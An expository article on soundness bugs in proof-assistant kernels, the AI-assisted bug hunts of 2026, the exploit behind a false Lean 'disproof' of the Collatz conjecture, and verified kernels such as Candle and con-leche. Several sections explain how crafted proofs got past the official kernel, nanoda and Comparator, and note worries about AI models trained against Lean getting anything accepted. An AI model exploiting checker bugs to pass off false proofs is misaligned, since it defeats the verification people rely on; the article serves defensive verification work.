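Compiled evaluation is acceptable when the kernel cannot do the job with reasonable time and memory, the compiled program is a fixed checker with a soundness theorem, and nobody who supplied the code has a reason to cheat. Anyone who publishes a theorem proved this way should also disclose the use of compiled evaluation. `bv_decide` usually meets these conditions, because every user runs the same checker and the input is only data. The Lean Language Reference describes such uses as generally trustworthy, but treats calls to `native_decide` on arbitrary code more cautiously. Stricter rules make sense for a library that many people build on, since every theorem that uses a lemma inherits its axioms. Mathlib, for example, does not accept proofs that use `native_decide`.

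For prize competitions and other cases where someone might cheat, the evaluation should stay in the kernel, and a tool such as Comparator should recheck the proof. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category. Because Tomar used AI tools to write the programs and both Lean proofs, the version without compiled evaluation is well worth its extra 52,000 processor hours.

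## How kernels have failed

Keeping every evaluation in the kernel helps only if the kernel is correct. The developers of Rocq, Lean and Isabelle have all fixed soundness bugs in their systems, and Rocq's public record of them goes back two decades. In 2026, people began using AI models to search for such bugs and found several within days.

### Rocq's list of critical bugs

Rocq's developers keep a file of known critical bugs in stable releases since version 8.0, released in 2004. The edition shipped with Coq 8.20, *critical-bugs.md*, lists 49 fixed bugs, one more that was probably harmless, and 6 that were still open.

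| Component | Fixed bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and comparison of terms | 19 | Different Coq names could become the same OCaml name, which made True and False identical |
| Universes | 7 | The kernel simplified the level Set + 2 to Set + 1 |
| Basic typing rules | 6 | The termination check failed to renumber some variables |
| Conflicts with axioms in the library | 6 | An axiom described a comparison of floating-point numbers incorrectly |
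| Module system | 5 | Compiled files left out some universe constraints |
| Primitive projections | 3 | The termination check skipped some arguments |
| Other | 3 | Coq did not properly check data that it loaded from compiled files |

Every type in Rocq itself has a type. If one type contained all types, including itself, a paradox similar to Russell's would make False provable. Rocq therefore arranges types in levels called universes, and its kernel collects constraints such as "level i is below level j". If the kernel loses a constraint, it can accept levels that form a cycle.

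The termination check prevents another way to prove False. Without the check, a function that only calls itself could have any type, so it would count as a proof of anything. Rocq accepts a recursive function only if each recursive call works on a smaller part of the argument.

The largest group of bugs is in the code that evaluates terms, including the bytecode and native evaluators. Rocq's separate checker, `coqchk`, uses neither evaluator when it rereads compiled files, so their errors do not affect it. Four of the 49 bugs are mistakes in numbering variables by position, which also gave Malecha and colleagues much trouble in MirrorShard.

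Some of these errors survived for years. On 23 May 2006, a developer added a feature that lets a type such as `list` move to whatever universe level its elements need. The change introduced two soundness bugs, which the developers fixed in October 2011 and January 2014. Two later entries concern universe constraints that the same feature failed to collect. The missing renumbering in the termination check probably dated from version 5.10, in the 1990s, and lasted until December 2008.

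Few of these bugs were likely to mislead an honest user. According to the file, the renumbering error is unlikely to occur by chance, and several others require a hand-made compiled file or a malicious plugin. But the file also lists one error in the module system as a high risk for anyone who uses a certain combination of features, and another that a user could exploit by mistake.

Two of the six open bugs affect the audit rather than the proof check. Rocq lets users switch off universe checking, and `Print Assumptions` is supposed to report when a theorem depends on this. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking*, a security advisory, describes how the record that checking was off can disappear when one module supplies a definition to another. A theorem that rests on a proof of False then appears to have no assumptions. `coqchk` rejects the compiled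 file, so a reader who runs both tools will catch this error.

### Isabelle and the HOL systems

Isabelle has no comparable list. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Paulson writes that Isabelle, which he created, has had few soundness bugs, though more than HOL Light or HOL4. He gives no numbers, and the systems have had different amounts of use and scrutiny, so the ranking is weak evidence of their relative soundness.

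Even with a small set of sound inference rules, a proof assistant can prove a contradiction if it admits a bad definition, as happened in Isabelle. Isabelle/HOL lets users define a constant separately for different types, and it has to reject circular definitions, such as a statement defined to be its own negation. In 2015, Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu described a gap in this check. Isabelle followed chains of definitions from constant to constant, but not chains that passed through the definition of a type. A constant could therefore depend on how many elements a type had while the type's elements depended on the constant, and some definitions of this kind led to a contradiction. Most of Lean's errors in 2026 were also in deciding which new definitions to admit.

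### Claude against four kernels

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin had the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 look for proofs of False in several kernels for about 72 hours, with hints from experts. It found seven in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. It also found two in nanoda, an independent checker for Lean that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and one in lean4lean, Mario Carneiro's version of the Lean kernel written in Lean.

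Seven proofs of False in three days is a lot for Rocq, whose developers had listed 49 critical bugs in twenty years. The experiment found none for Lean, but this does not show that Lean's kernel was safer, because the hints for Rocq were more precise. Lean's kernel also had at least one bug to find. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* documents a false proof, built in August, that is also accepted by version 4.28.0 of the official kernel, which dates from around the time of the experiment.

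One of the Rocq bugs credited to Stérin, together with Jonathan Brossard, is in the termination check. According to VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint*, the kernel checked which arguments stay the same from one recursive call to the next, but it examined only the calls each function makes to itself. When functions called one another, it ignored those calls, so an argument could grow with every call while the kernel treated it as constant.

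Soundness bugs have also started to appear in databases of security holes. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026) records a universe-checking bug in Rocq. The entry was opened on 24 August and closed in October, when the Linux distribution Fedora had packages with the fix. Treating a soundness bug as a security hole makes sense if a proof is meant to convince someone who does not trust its author.

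### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Start with any positive whole number. If it is even, halve it; if it is odd, triple it and add one. The Collatz conjecture states that repeating this always leads to 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, made with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. It had no gaps marked as unproved, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains how this happened. (Leonardo de Moura is Lean's original author.)

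The official kernel's error concerned nested inductive types. An example is a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees, so that the type of trees occurs inside another type, `list`. Lean's kernel handles this by generating an auxiliary type, in effect a special version of `list` for trees. The parameter of `list` is the type of its elements, and the auxiliary type mentions it because lists contain elements. But a type can also have a phantom parameter, one that none of its data mention. When the kernel generated the auxiliary type, it dropped anything supplied for a phantom parameter and never checked it. An expression with the wrong type could therefore go undetected and later contribute to a proof of False.

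Nanoda did check that place, but it did not verify the structure name recorded in a projection, an expression that extracts a field from a structure. Kumar's proof put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in the one place that the official kernel did not check. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's error, and Bailey's project had fixed it a week before the Lean bug was reported, so a current copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof.

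De Moura reports that Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested instead that AI models had recently become good enough to find both errors.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.2 warn that the bug could get past Comparator. That tool ran the official kernel on the exported proof, which still contained the bad expression.

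Nobody was likely to make this mistake by accident, because Lean's elaborator checks the arguments that the kernel missed. The proof had to use a metaprogram to send the type's declaration directly to the kernel. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the same declaration produces an error at once when written as ordinary source code. It also says that Kumar, a co-author of the verified prover Candle, used the disproof to draw attention to his company, and that anyone who reviewed the proof could see it was cheating.

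Some participants in the discussion wanted Lean to restrict metaprogramming. De Moura rejected this because users should not have to trust the elaborator, which an attacker can bypass anyway by writing a compiled file or changing the program's memory. The kernel has to reject a badly typed declaration wherever it comes from.

### The bug hunt that followed

Kumar's bug was the second that summer. A week earlier, Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.1 had announced a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's kernel rejects a definition or theorem that contains a free variable, one that nothing introduces. It did not check opaque declarations, whose values stay hidden from later proofs, for free variables. A proof that exploited the bug could not pass Comparator.

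After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI model specialised in cybersecurity to search the kernel for bugs. De Moura links six fixes to this work. Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.33.0 classify three of them as repairs of soundness bugs and one as a possible repair. The other two had no known effect on soundness. Only one of the three definite soundness bugs could get past Comparator. On 1 August, de Moura wrote that nanoda caught all the mistakes Selsam had found.

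Version 4.33.1, released on 21 August, fixed two more soundness bugs in the kernel. According to the release notes (2026), nanoda also accepted a false proof based on one of these bugs.

| What went wrong in Lean's kernel | Fixed in | Nanoda |
|---|---|---|
| Values for phantom parameters of nested types went unchecked | 4.32.2 | Rejects the expression, but an old version had a second error |
| The kernel did not recognise some universe levels that can turn out to be Prop | 4.33.0 | Rejects |
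| User-chosen names could clash with the kernel's own names for nested types | 4.33.0 | Rejects |
| An error in the module system | 4.33.0 | Rejects |
| The test for propositions gave a wrong answer on some malformed types | 4.33.1 | Accepted a false proof |
| Answers from the equality test depended on earlier questions | 4.33.1 | Rejects |

Prop, in the second row, is the type of all propositions. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. This is convenient because nobody has to care which proof a theorem used, but it means that programs must not be able to extract data from a proof. If one "proof" of a proposition contained true and another contained false, the two would be equal under Lean's rule, and extracting their contents would show that true equals false. The kernel must therefore reliably determine what is a proposition.

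The error that nanoda shared was in this test. The kernel computed the type of an expression and checked whether the result was Prop. If the computation got stuck, the kernel treated the expression as a non-proposition instead of rejecting it as malformed, so the ban on extracting data did not apply. The developers corrected the function, then found a copy of the old version in another file that needed the same repair.

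The last error in the table came from a cache meant to save time. On its own, Lean's equality test never accepts two different things as equal, but it sometimes fails to recognise that two things are equal. It can accept that a equals b and that b equals c, yet reject that a equals c. The kernel cached its positive answers by grouping equal expressions, so after the first two comparisons it would also accept the third. That answer was correct, but the kernel's results now depended on what it had compared before, and a carefully built input could make it generate a recursor (the basic recursion scheme for a type) whose behaviour did not match its stated type. An OpenAI agent used this to produce two proofs of False. The kernel now caches each pair separately and checks the recursors it generates.

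The same release also fixed errors in memory management and required a newer version of the library for large integers. These are part of the code around the kernel, as is the string function that Trail of Bits found in September while testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer.

Few of the kernel errors involve everyday logic, such as "and", "or" or "for all". Most are in the treatment of new types and in shortcuts that were supposed not to matter. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) had given a reason to expect this, namely that soundness bugs tend to occur in places that tests do not reach because the developer never thought of the error. A second programmer might think of it, and a model that tries thousands of odd inputs can find it without anticipating it.

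### The Lean Kernel Arena

One response is to collect unusual inputs and test checkers on them. Breitner started the Lean Kernel Arena in January 2026. It runs Lean checkers on valid and invalid exported proofs, and ranks the checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept. It had five checkers in February and 36 entries by late November, including two versions of the official kernel and programs written in COBOL, Fortran and TeX. By then its tests included 97 invalid proofs.

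| Checker | Invalid proofs rejected (of 97) | Valid proofs accepted (of 150) | Processor time for Mathlib | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, version 4.35.0 | 97 | 150 | 33.7 min | 9.9 GB |
| nanoda | 97 | 148 | 16.0 min | 5.9 GB |
| lean4lean | 97 | 143 | 40.3 min | 9.9 GB |

A perfect score means only that a checker has none of the errors people have written tests for. The exploit behind the Collatz disproof became a test only after it had worked, so the official kernel could have had a perfect score the day before. The tests are more useful to people who write new checkers. Breitner noted in the discussion *Lean Kernel Arena* (2026) that just writing the first small tests exposed faults in both nanoda and lean4lean.

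Six of the 36 entries, including programs in Rust, C++, Fortran and Lean, accept the same invalid proof about recursors for nested types. Writing a kernel in a different language can prevent memory management errors, but it does not help a programmer who misunderstands what the kernel should check.

Lean has no complete specification apart from the official kernel. Breitner asked whether other checkers should copy the kernel even in its odd corner cases. The Lean Kernel Arena now has a separate group of 30 tests that a checker may either accept or reject, and the leading checkers often give different results on them. But a checker that copies the kernel too closely is not much use as an independent check. The Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes lean4lean as derived from the C++ kernel and "not really an independent implementation". Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its treatment of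 inductive types was ported from the C++ kernel.

### What belongs in a kernel

Paulson published his essay five days after Kumar's disproof. He thinks Lean's kernel does too much. Nested inductive types caused this bug, and he attributes a number of Rocq's bugs to recursive functions and pattern matching. He argues that none of these features has to be in the kernel in set theory or HOL, because one can derive them from a few basic principles.

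The even numbers can be defined as the smallest set that an operation leaves unchanged. Let F be the operation that takes a set of numbers X and returns the set containing 0 and n + 2 for every n in X. If X is a subset of Y, then F(X) is a subset of F(Y). For every operation with this property, one can prove that there is a smallest set X with F(X) = X. For F, this is the set of even numbers. The principle of induction follows because any set that contains 0 and is closed under adding 2 must include all the even numbers. Isabelle constructs lists, trees and other data types along these lines. For recursive functions, it starts from a relation under which arguments cannot keep getting smaller forever, and proves by induction that a function satisfying the equations exists.

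All this takes a lot of code, and Paulson compares writing it to breaking rocks. But the code produces theorems through the kernel's ordinary rules, so a mistake in it makes a definition fail, whereas the same mistake in Lean's kernel can lead to a proof of False. Paulson cites Bertrand Russell's remark that postulating what one wants has the advantages of theft over honest toil. In the 1980s Paulson derived a general form of recursion inside a type theory that lacked it, and years later he found a paper that wrongly credited him with adding recursion to the theory.

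Paulson also objects to stored proofs. The LCF approach does without them, and he knew of no case in which an independent checker had found a soundness error that the main kernel had missed. He compares keeping proof terms to towing a spare car in case the first breaks down, only to find that the spare doesn't work either. In his view, the systems that store proofs are also the ones that put everything into the kernel, so he blames stored proofs for the kernel's failures.

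De Moura draws the opposite conclusion from the same events. Because Lean stores proofs, anyone can check them with a program that shares no code with the kernel. The Collatz disproof got past both checkers only because of two unrelated bugs, one of which the developers had already fixed. Comparator's public website now runs nanoda by default and updates it daily.

Whether to store proofs and how large the kernel should be are separate disputes. Storing proofs does not require a large kernel, since a HOL system can log its steps and still derive its data types. Computation better explains why Lean and Rocq build in inductive types. Reflective proofs need a kernel that can unfold recursive definitions by itself. With derived functions, each unfolding is a separate inference step, and users who need speed have to trust a code generator, as in Isabelle. Paulson admits that he does not know exactly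 why type theories cannot derive more, but he suspects a technical reason.

The evidence supports Paulson on kernel size. The components he would remove account for the Collatz bug, several of the bugs that followed, and a good part of Rocq's list. Stored proofs seem less of a problem than his comparison suggests, at least for checking. All of Mathlib fits in a 5.9 GB file. Nanoda checks it in a quarter of an hour of processor time, and the fastest entry in the Arena needs about a minute.

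### Whether second checkers catch anything

Paulson's claim that independent checkers had caught nothing is ambiguous, because "catch" can mean two things. A second checker can reject a false proof that someone built to exploit an error in one kernel, which shows that the second checker does not have the same error. Or it can reject a proof that people were relying on, and so reveal an error that nobody knew about.

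Nanoda's results in July and August were of the first kind. Selsam's model found the mistakes by searching the official kernel, and nanoda turned out not to share them. This was useful because anyone who had tried to pass off a false theorem with one of those bugs alone would have failed if the judges also ran nanoda. But three weeks after de Moura's post, nanoda and the official kernel both accepted the same false proof.

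The best example of the second kind is in Coq's list. In March 2014, the developers fixed a bug that Enrico Tassi had found by running `coqchk` on the Mathematical Components library, a large body of formal algebra. Coq had not been saving certain universe constraints in its compiled files, so a contradiction spread over several files could go unnoticed. This is the bug that a user could have exploited by mistake, and it had probably been there since version 8.2. So a separate checker has found a soundness error in real use at least once, although the entry mentions no false theorem in the library. But `coqchk` is not fully independent, because it comes from the same developers and some bugs in the list affect both it and the kernel.

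Honest users rarely trigger these bugs, so there was little to catch in the twenty years that produced only one success. This changes when a proof's author has an incentive to get anything at all accepted, which is why some people worry about AI models trained against Lean. Against such an author, the number of checkers matters less than how different their errors are. The phantom parameter was especially useful for an attack because the official kernel ignored its contents, so an attacker could fill it with any expression that another checker wrongly accepted. To defeat a third checker as well, the attacker would have needed an expression that both the second and third checkers wrongly accepted. An attack would be harder still if the judges chose their checkers only after receiving the proof.

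Breitner has since written a checker, lean-inductive-models, that draws on both sides of the argument. It translates the inductive types that a Lean proof declares into simpler ones, so it does some of Paulson's honest toil on a stored proof. It rejected both of the exploits based on the equality test and rejects all 97 invalid proofs in the Arena. Carneiro aims to go beyond a second check by proving that lean4lean implements Lean's logic correctly. His proof did not yet cover inductive types in the summer of 2026. De Moura expects that the proof would have exposed the Collatz bug, because it could not have succeeded at that point.

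## Kernels that come with a correctness proof

A second checker protects users from the first one's errors only if it does not share them. A correctness proof can rule out programming errors in a kernel altogether. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that such a proof was always the real fix for the bugs revealed that summer.

To verify a kernel, people first define the expressions and inference rules of its logic inside a proof assistant. They give every statement a meaning, usually by translating it into set theory. They write the kernel as a program that the proof assistant can reason about. Then they prove that every statement the program accepts is true under that meaning.

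The proof often has two parts. The first shows that the rules lead only to true statements, a mathematical result that holds for any kernel of the same logic. The second shows that this particular program accepts only what the rules allow. This second part fails if the programmer forgot a check, as happened with the phantom parameters behind the Collatz disproof. Neither part shows that the kernel accepts any proofs. A kernel that rejects every proof would be easy to verify, like an evenness checker that always returns false, so people also have to run a verified kernel on a real library.

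People have worked on this for a long time. *Lean4Lean* lists earlier verifications for HOL Light, Isabelle and Metamath Zero, and one for Coq that goes back to 1997. Four more recent projects differ in what they prove and how far down they go:

| Kernel | Theorem | Assumption | Lowest level the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle, for HOL | Every theorem the program exports is valid | A set theory strong enough to interpret HOL | Machine code |
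| MetaRocq's checker, for much of Rocq's logic | The checker accepts the terms that Rocq's rules allow, and no others | Evaluation always ends, and the termination check works | A function in Rocq, and the first stage of compiling it |
| lean4lean, for Lean | Unfinished; so far, the main functions follow Lean's rules while the environment stays fixed | Several conjectures about the rules | A function in Lean |
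| con-leche, for Lean | Every accepted environment has a model in set theory | The set theory is consistent | A function in Lean; for its relative con-ron, Rust source code |

### Candle

Myreen (2019), in *Computational Reflection, Theorem Provers and Verification*, describes an LCF prover as three layers: the logic, the ML program that implements it, and the compiled machine code. He counts only 544 lines in HOL Light's kernel, few enough for a person to read in full. Nobody can read all the machine code, and compilers sometimes produce incorrect code, as GCC did for a comparison of 1 and 255.

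Candle is a copy of HOL Light whose correctness proof covers all three layers, from the logic to the machine code. Oskar Abrahamsson, Myreen, Ramana Kumar and Thomas Sewell presented it in 2022. They wrote it in CakeML, a dialect of ML whose compiler has been proved in HOL4 to produce machine code that behaves like the source program. Other HOL4 proofs show that HOL's rules are sound and that Candle's kernel follows them. Together, these proofs give one theorem about the machine code: every theorem that the running program exports is valid in higher-order logic. This result assumes that a suitable set theory exists, which HOL4 cannot prove.

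Users of an LCF prover type ML code at a prompt, and the type `thm` must stay protected whatever they type. Candle therefore includes the CakeML compiler and compiles each command as it arrives. Its correctness proof also covers all the code that users might enter, so they cannot forge a theorem by exploiting a gap in the type checker.

HOL Light derives every step of a calculation, so at first Candle was slow at computing for the same reason. In 2023 Abrahamsson and Myreen added a compute rule to the kernel. It works on a simple kind of data, natural numbers and pairs, from which users can build lists and trees. Suppose a user has defined the factorial function and proved the equation

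fact(n) = if n = 0 then 1 else n · fact(n − 1)

The user passes this theorem and the expression fact(10) to the compute rule. The rule first checks that multiplication, subtraction and the other basic operations have their usual definitions. It then translates the equation into a small program, runs it with an interpreter that uses built-in arithmetic on large integers, and returns the theorem fact(10) = 3628800. If the equations make the interpreter loop forever, the rule never returns a theorem.

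Abrahamsson and Myreen proved that HOL's existing rules can derive every equation the compute rule returns. The rule therefore makes no new theorem provable, and they did not have to change the proof that HOL's logic is sound. On some calculations, the rule was several orders of magnitude faster than inference. Grégoire and Leroy proved the design of Rocq's `vm_compute` correct, but users have to trust its code. In Candle, the proof also covers the interpreter, down to the machine code. HOL4's developers have since added a version of the rule to their own kernel, which has no such proof.

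### MetaRocq

Type theory makes a kernel harder to verify, because the kernel has to evaluate expressions to compare types. If an evaluation never ends, neither does the check. The MetaRocq project, led by Matthieu Sozeau, faced this problem from the start, because its type checker is a function in Rocq, which accepts only functions that terminate. The type checker terminates only if evaluation in Rocq's logic always does. The project assumes this property, called normalisation.

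The assumption is strong, because consistency follows from it. A proof of False would evaluate to a final form beginning with one of False's constructors, but False has none. MetaRocq's theorem therefore shows that the checker follows Rocq's rules, but users must still trust that the rules are consistent. Sozeau and colleagues later proved the converse, that the checker accepts every term the rules allow, which would not hold for a checker that rejects everything.

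MetaRocq also assumes that Rocq's termination check works correctly. This assumption is risky because several of Rocq's soundness bugs were in that check, including one found in the 2026 experiment with Claude. If the check accepts a function that runs forever, the normalisation assumption is false for the system people use, and the theorem no longer applies to it. Lean's kernel has no such check because Lean expresses recursion through recursors.

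The checker cannot yet handle Rocq's own standard library. According to *Lean4Lean*, it lacks one of Rocq's rules for comparing functions and the feature that lets a type such as `list` move between universe levels. Even so, the project exposed a bug in Rocq when people tried to prove that an unused variable can always be removed from the assumptions without affecting the result.

### lean4lean

Whereas Sozeau's project proved things first and added features later, Mario Carneiro began lean4lean by writing a complete checker in Lean and then started to verify it. The checker could handle all of Mathlib and ran about 30% slower than the official kernel.

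Carneiro's proof connects the kernel's expressions, which are built for speed, to the simpler ones in the specification. The kernel's have binary numerals, named variables and direct access to the fields of a structure. The specification allows only six forms of expression, so the numeral 1000 becomes a thousand successors applied to zero. Carneiro defined when a specification expression is a translation of a kernel expression. He then proved, for example, that if the kernel's equality test returns true for two well-typed expressions, their translations are definitionally equal under Lean's rules. He has similar theorems for the functions that evaluate expressions and find their types.

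He could not assume normalisation, because it is false for Lean. Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand found a way to make evaluation run forever using proofs of propositions, and their method also affects equality checks outside proofs. Lean4lean limits how deeply its main functions can call one another. The limit is 1,000 nested calls, which is enough for Mathlib. When lean4lean reaches it, it stops and reports an error, which is safe because the checker does not accept a proof when it reports an error.

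While trying to verify the code, Carneiro found a soundness bug in a function he could not prove correct. Lean stores a number with each expression to show whether it contains variables from outside, so the kernel can skip work if there are none. The number has to fit into a few bits. If it was too big, the code printed an error message and continued with the default value zero, which means "no variables". Carneiro then built an exploit from a universe level with its variable buried under 2²⁴ layers. Lean treated that level as if it had no variable, which was enough to make two different universes equal.

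Lean's developers changed the code so that the program crashes instead of carrying on. This removes the danger, but part of the verification still assumes that the stored number is always right, which is false in Lean's logic for very large expressions. Formally, a proof from a false assumption establishes nothing. In practice the program crashes before it reaches a counterexample, but Lean's logic contains no fact about crashes that Carneiro could use in the proof.

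Several theorems Carneiro needs are also still conjectures. The main one is unique typing, which states that if an expression has two types, those types are definitionally equal. He thought he had proved it in his 2019 thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean*. That proof sorts typing statements into levels and requires that substituting an expression of level j into one of level i gives level max(i, j). It may instead give i + j, so the induction fails. Carneiro still believes the conjecture is true. The thesis's argument that Lean is consistent still holds because it can be made without unique typing.

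His paper leaves inductive types and additions to the environment unfinished. In October 2026, de Moura (2026) wrote in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that he expected the verification to be complete within a few months. In December, Breitner passed on a rumour that an AI system had finished the theory, though nobody had published it. A finished proof would be valuable even alongside other verified kernels, because Lean4lean does the same things in the same order as the official C++ kernel. A theorem about Lean4lean is therefore good evidence about the C++ kernel.

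### Lean's types as sets

The thesis also supplied the meaning that a verified Lean kernel needs. It assigns a set to each Lean expression. Write ⟦e⟧ for the set assigned to e. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, summarise Carneiro's result in three facts:

- If P is a proposition, ⟦P⟧ is either empty or contains a single fixed object, which stands for a proof.
- If e has type T, then ⟦e⟧ is an element of ⟦T⟧.
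- If e and e′ are definitionally equal, then ⟦e⟧ = ⟦e′⟧.

Consistency follows because the set for False is empty, and a proof p of False would make ⟦p⟧ an element of it. The first fact also explains why Lean can treat any two proofs of a proposition as equal, since both must stand for the same object.

Modeling Lean's universes requires stronger assumptions than ZFC, the usual system of axioms for set theory. The set that models a universe has to be closed under everything Lean can do with types, such as forming the type of all functions from one type to another. ZFC cannot prove that sets this large exist, so set theorists get them from inaccessible cardinals, which are too large to reach by any combination of the usual operations on smaller sets. A single Lean proof uses finitely many universes, so it needs only finitely many of these cardinals, but Carneiro assumes infinitely many to cover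 all proofs at once.

Lean's users have in effect already made this assumption. Benjamin Werner showed in 1997 how to build set theory inside a type theory like Lean's, including as many inaccessible cardinals as one likes. Together with Carneiro's model, this means Lean's logic is consistent if and only if the set theory is. If the set theory were contradictory, False would be provable in Lean, and a flawless kernel would correctly accept the proof.

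Bresolin and Mamino show that Lean and this set theory prove exactly the same theorems about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. A mathematician who accepts the set theory should therefore also believe what Lean proves about them. Consistency alone would not justify this. One direction of the proof uses Carneiro's model, in which the set for Lean's natural numbers matches the ordinary natural numbers, with the ordinary addition and multiplication. So if someone proves the twin prime conjecture in Lean, there are infinitely many twin primes in the usual sense.

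### A checker that justified every step

Breitner was on leave when the Lean bugs came out in July 2026. Lean4lean's theory was unfinished, so he looked for a way to do without it. He thought of a checker that would justify each step it took, without a general proof of its correctness.

On 30 July he asked Claude to build this into a copy of nanoda, the Rust checker. The new version contained a small LCF-style prover for set theory. Whenever the checker evaluated e to e′, it also had to prove ⟦e⟧ = ⟦e′⟧, and whenever it found that e had type t, it had to prove ⟦e⟧ ∈ ⟦t⟧. If a bug led the checker to a false step, it would get stuck there because the step had no proof.

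After a few weeks the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but Breitner concluded that it would never be fast enough. It was slowed by the amount of set theory it had to write down and pass around, and by a step that type checkers perform all the time. To evaluate (λx. b) a, the checker replaces x by a in b. In set theory this is valid only if ⟦a⟧ belongs to the domain of the function. Type theory guarantees this, because the whole expression has a type and the rule that gave it one required a to have the right type. The set-theoretic prover had only the fact that the whole expression stood for an element of some set, which does not even show that λx. b stands for a function. The checker therefore had to work out the types again before each replacement just to write the proof, the kind of extra work Breitner calls the "certification tax".

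He abandoned the program but kept the part that builds Lean's inductive types out of five basic ones and proves that their evaluation rules hold. This part became lean-inductive-models, which is why he regards the failed attempt as a crucial step towards con-leche.

### con-leche

A checker that justifies every step is like a tactic that derives every step: it pays for the argument again on each use. The alternative is the same as it was for linear arithmetic, to prove the procedure correct once and then just run it. Con-leche is a kernel of this kind. Claude wrote both the program and its proof, in Lean, under heavy supervision by Breitner at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. de Moura describes it as the first Lean kernel that is written in Lean and has a proof of consistency. The theorem is:

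for every environment E, if con-leche accepts E, then E has a model in set theory

A model assigns sets to everything in the environment, following Carneiro's construction, so that each proof is an element of the set for its statement. Since the set for False is empty, no environment that con-leche accepts can contain a proof of False. This also means con-leche cannot accept every axiom a user might add, because an axiom that states False has no model.

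The theorem assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Under that assumption, it rules out any error that would let con-leche accept a proof of False, including the kinds of error that occurred in the official kernel that summer: missing checks, name clashes, and caches that changed the answer. This applies to every shortcut con-leche takes, whether or not anyone thought to test it.

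Unlike lean4lean's specification, this one relates the program directly to sets. Con-leche would satisfy the specification even if it accepted something that Lean's rules forbid but that is true in the model. This would not matter to anyone who cares only about truth, but it means that the evidence that con-leche and the official kernel accept the same proofs comes from running both, not from the theorem.

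Con-leche accepts all of Mathlib and is faster than the official kernel. It executes 31% fewer instructions and takes about 100 seconds with eight threads. This is surprising for a program written in Lean, since Carneiro attributed lean4lean's slower speed mainly to Lean's compiler and data representation. Con-leche depends on the same compiler, so its speed probably comes from a better checking method. A proof helps here because a developer can try an aggressive shortcut and find out whether it is safe.

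The proof also needs maintenance. Arthur Adjedj is simplifying Lean's logic and the official kernel, and Breitner has to make each change in con-leche too and repair its proof. This is slow, but if a planned change would make Lean unsound, the repair should fail before users get the new version.

### con-ron

Con-leche's theorem is about a Lean function, but the computer runs machine code that Lean's compiler generates from that function. The machine code also relies on Lean's runtime, including its memory management and large-integer library. Neither the compiler nor the runtime has been proved correct, so either could contain errors. In April 2026, Claude found a buffer overflow in the runtime.

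To guard against such errors, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code, to prove in Lean that con-ron refines con-leche's algorithm. This means that con-ron may differ in details, such as how it stores data, but accepts an environment only if con-leche's algorithm would. The consistency theorem therefore applies to con-ron too, without being proved again.

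Anyone who checks a proof with both programs should know which failures could affect both:

| If this is wrong | con-leche | con-ron |
|---|---|---|
| The definition of a model | Affected | Affected |
| The consistency proof, or the kernel that checked it | Affected | Affected |
| The assumption about set theory | Affected | Affected |
| Lean's compiler, runtime or large-integer library | Affected | Not affected when it runs |
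| Aeneas, or the Rust compiler and its libraries | Not affected | Affected |

The first row deserves the most attention from human readers. If the definition of a model were too weak, for instance because it allowed a nonempty set for False, the theorem would be true but useless, and every kernel could check the proof without detecting an error. Using both con-leche and con-ron doesn't protect against this, since con-ron inherits its specification from con-leche.

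The pair gives strong protection against errors in compilers and runtimes. de Moura argues that any remaining soundness bug in con-leche is most likely in the compiler or runtime, and that the same bug is very unlikely to occur in Rust as well. However, Clang, the C compiler Lean usually uses, and the standard Rust compiler both generate machine code with LLVM, so an LLVM bug could affect both programs. It would still have to make two different programs accept the same false proof, which is hard to imagine happening by accident.

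Lean's command `lake check --paranoid` runs both programs, along with nanoda, lean4lean and the official kernel. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects damaged memory, rather than continuing and possibly giving a wrong answer. In November 2026 con-leche and con-ron were among the checkers that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

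### Below the source code

Of these kernels, only Candle has a proof that reaches machine code. The proof relies on a mathematical description of what each processor instruction does to memory and registers. It assumes that the real chip matches this description, that the operating system loads the right program, and that nothing else overwrites the program's memory.

Chips can have design errors, as in 1994, when Intel's Pentium processor turned out to divide certain numbers incorrectly. Proofs can cover chip designs too. In 2019 Andreas Lööw, Kumar, Myreen and colleagues built a simple processor called Silver and verified it down to its description in Verilog, a language engineers use to design circuits. They could then prove that a CakeML program runs correctly on that circuit. The proof doesn't cover the tools that turn the description into a physical chip, and even a perfect chip can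 have a random fault when a stray particle flips a bit in memory.

No proof can exclude faults of that kind, but rerunning the check on a different computer is an easy way to deal with them. A random fault will hardly ever turn a rejection into an acceptance, and it will not do so twice on different computers. Using another make of processor also protects against most design errors. For an ordinary theorem, this takes a few minutes and does more good than a proof about the circuit would. The case for Candle's approach is stronger for the compiler, because a compiler bug recurs on every run and every machine.

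### An old kernel vouches for the new one

Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof. This looks circular, since people wanted con-leche precisely because they had found bugs in the official kernel.

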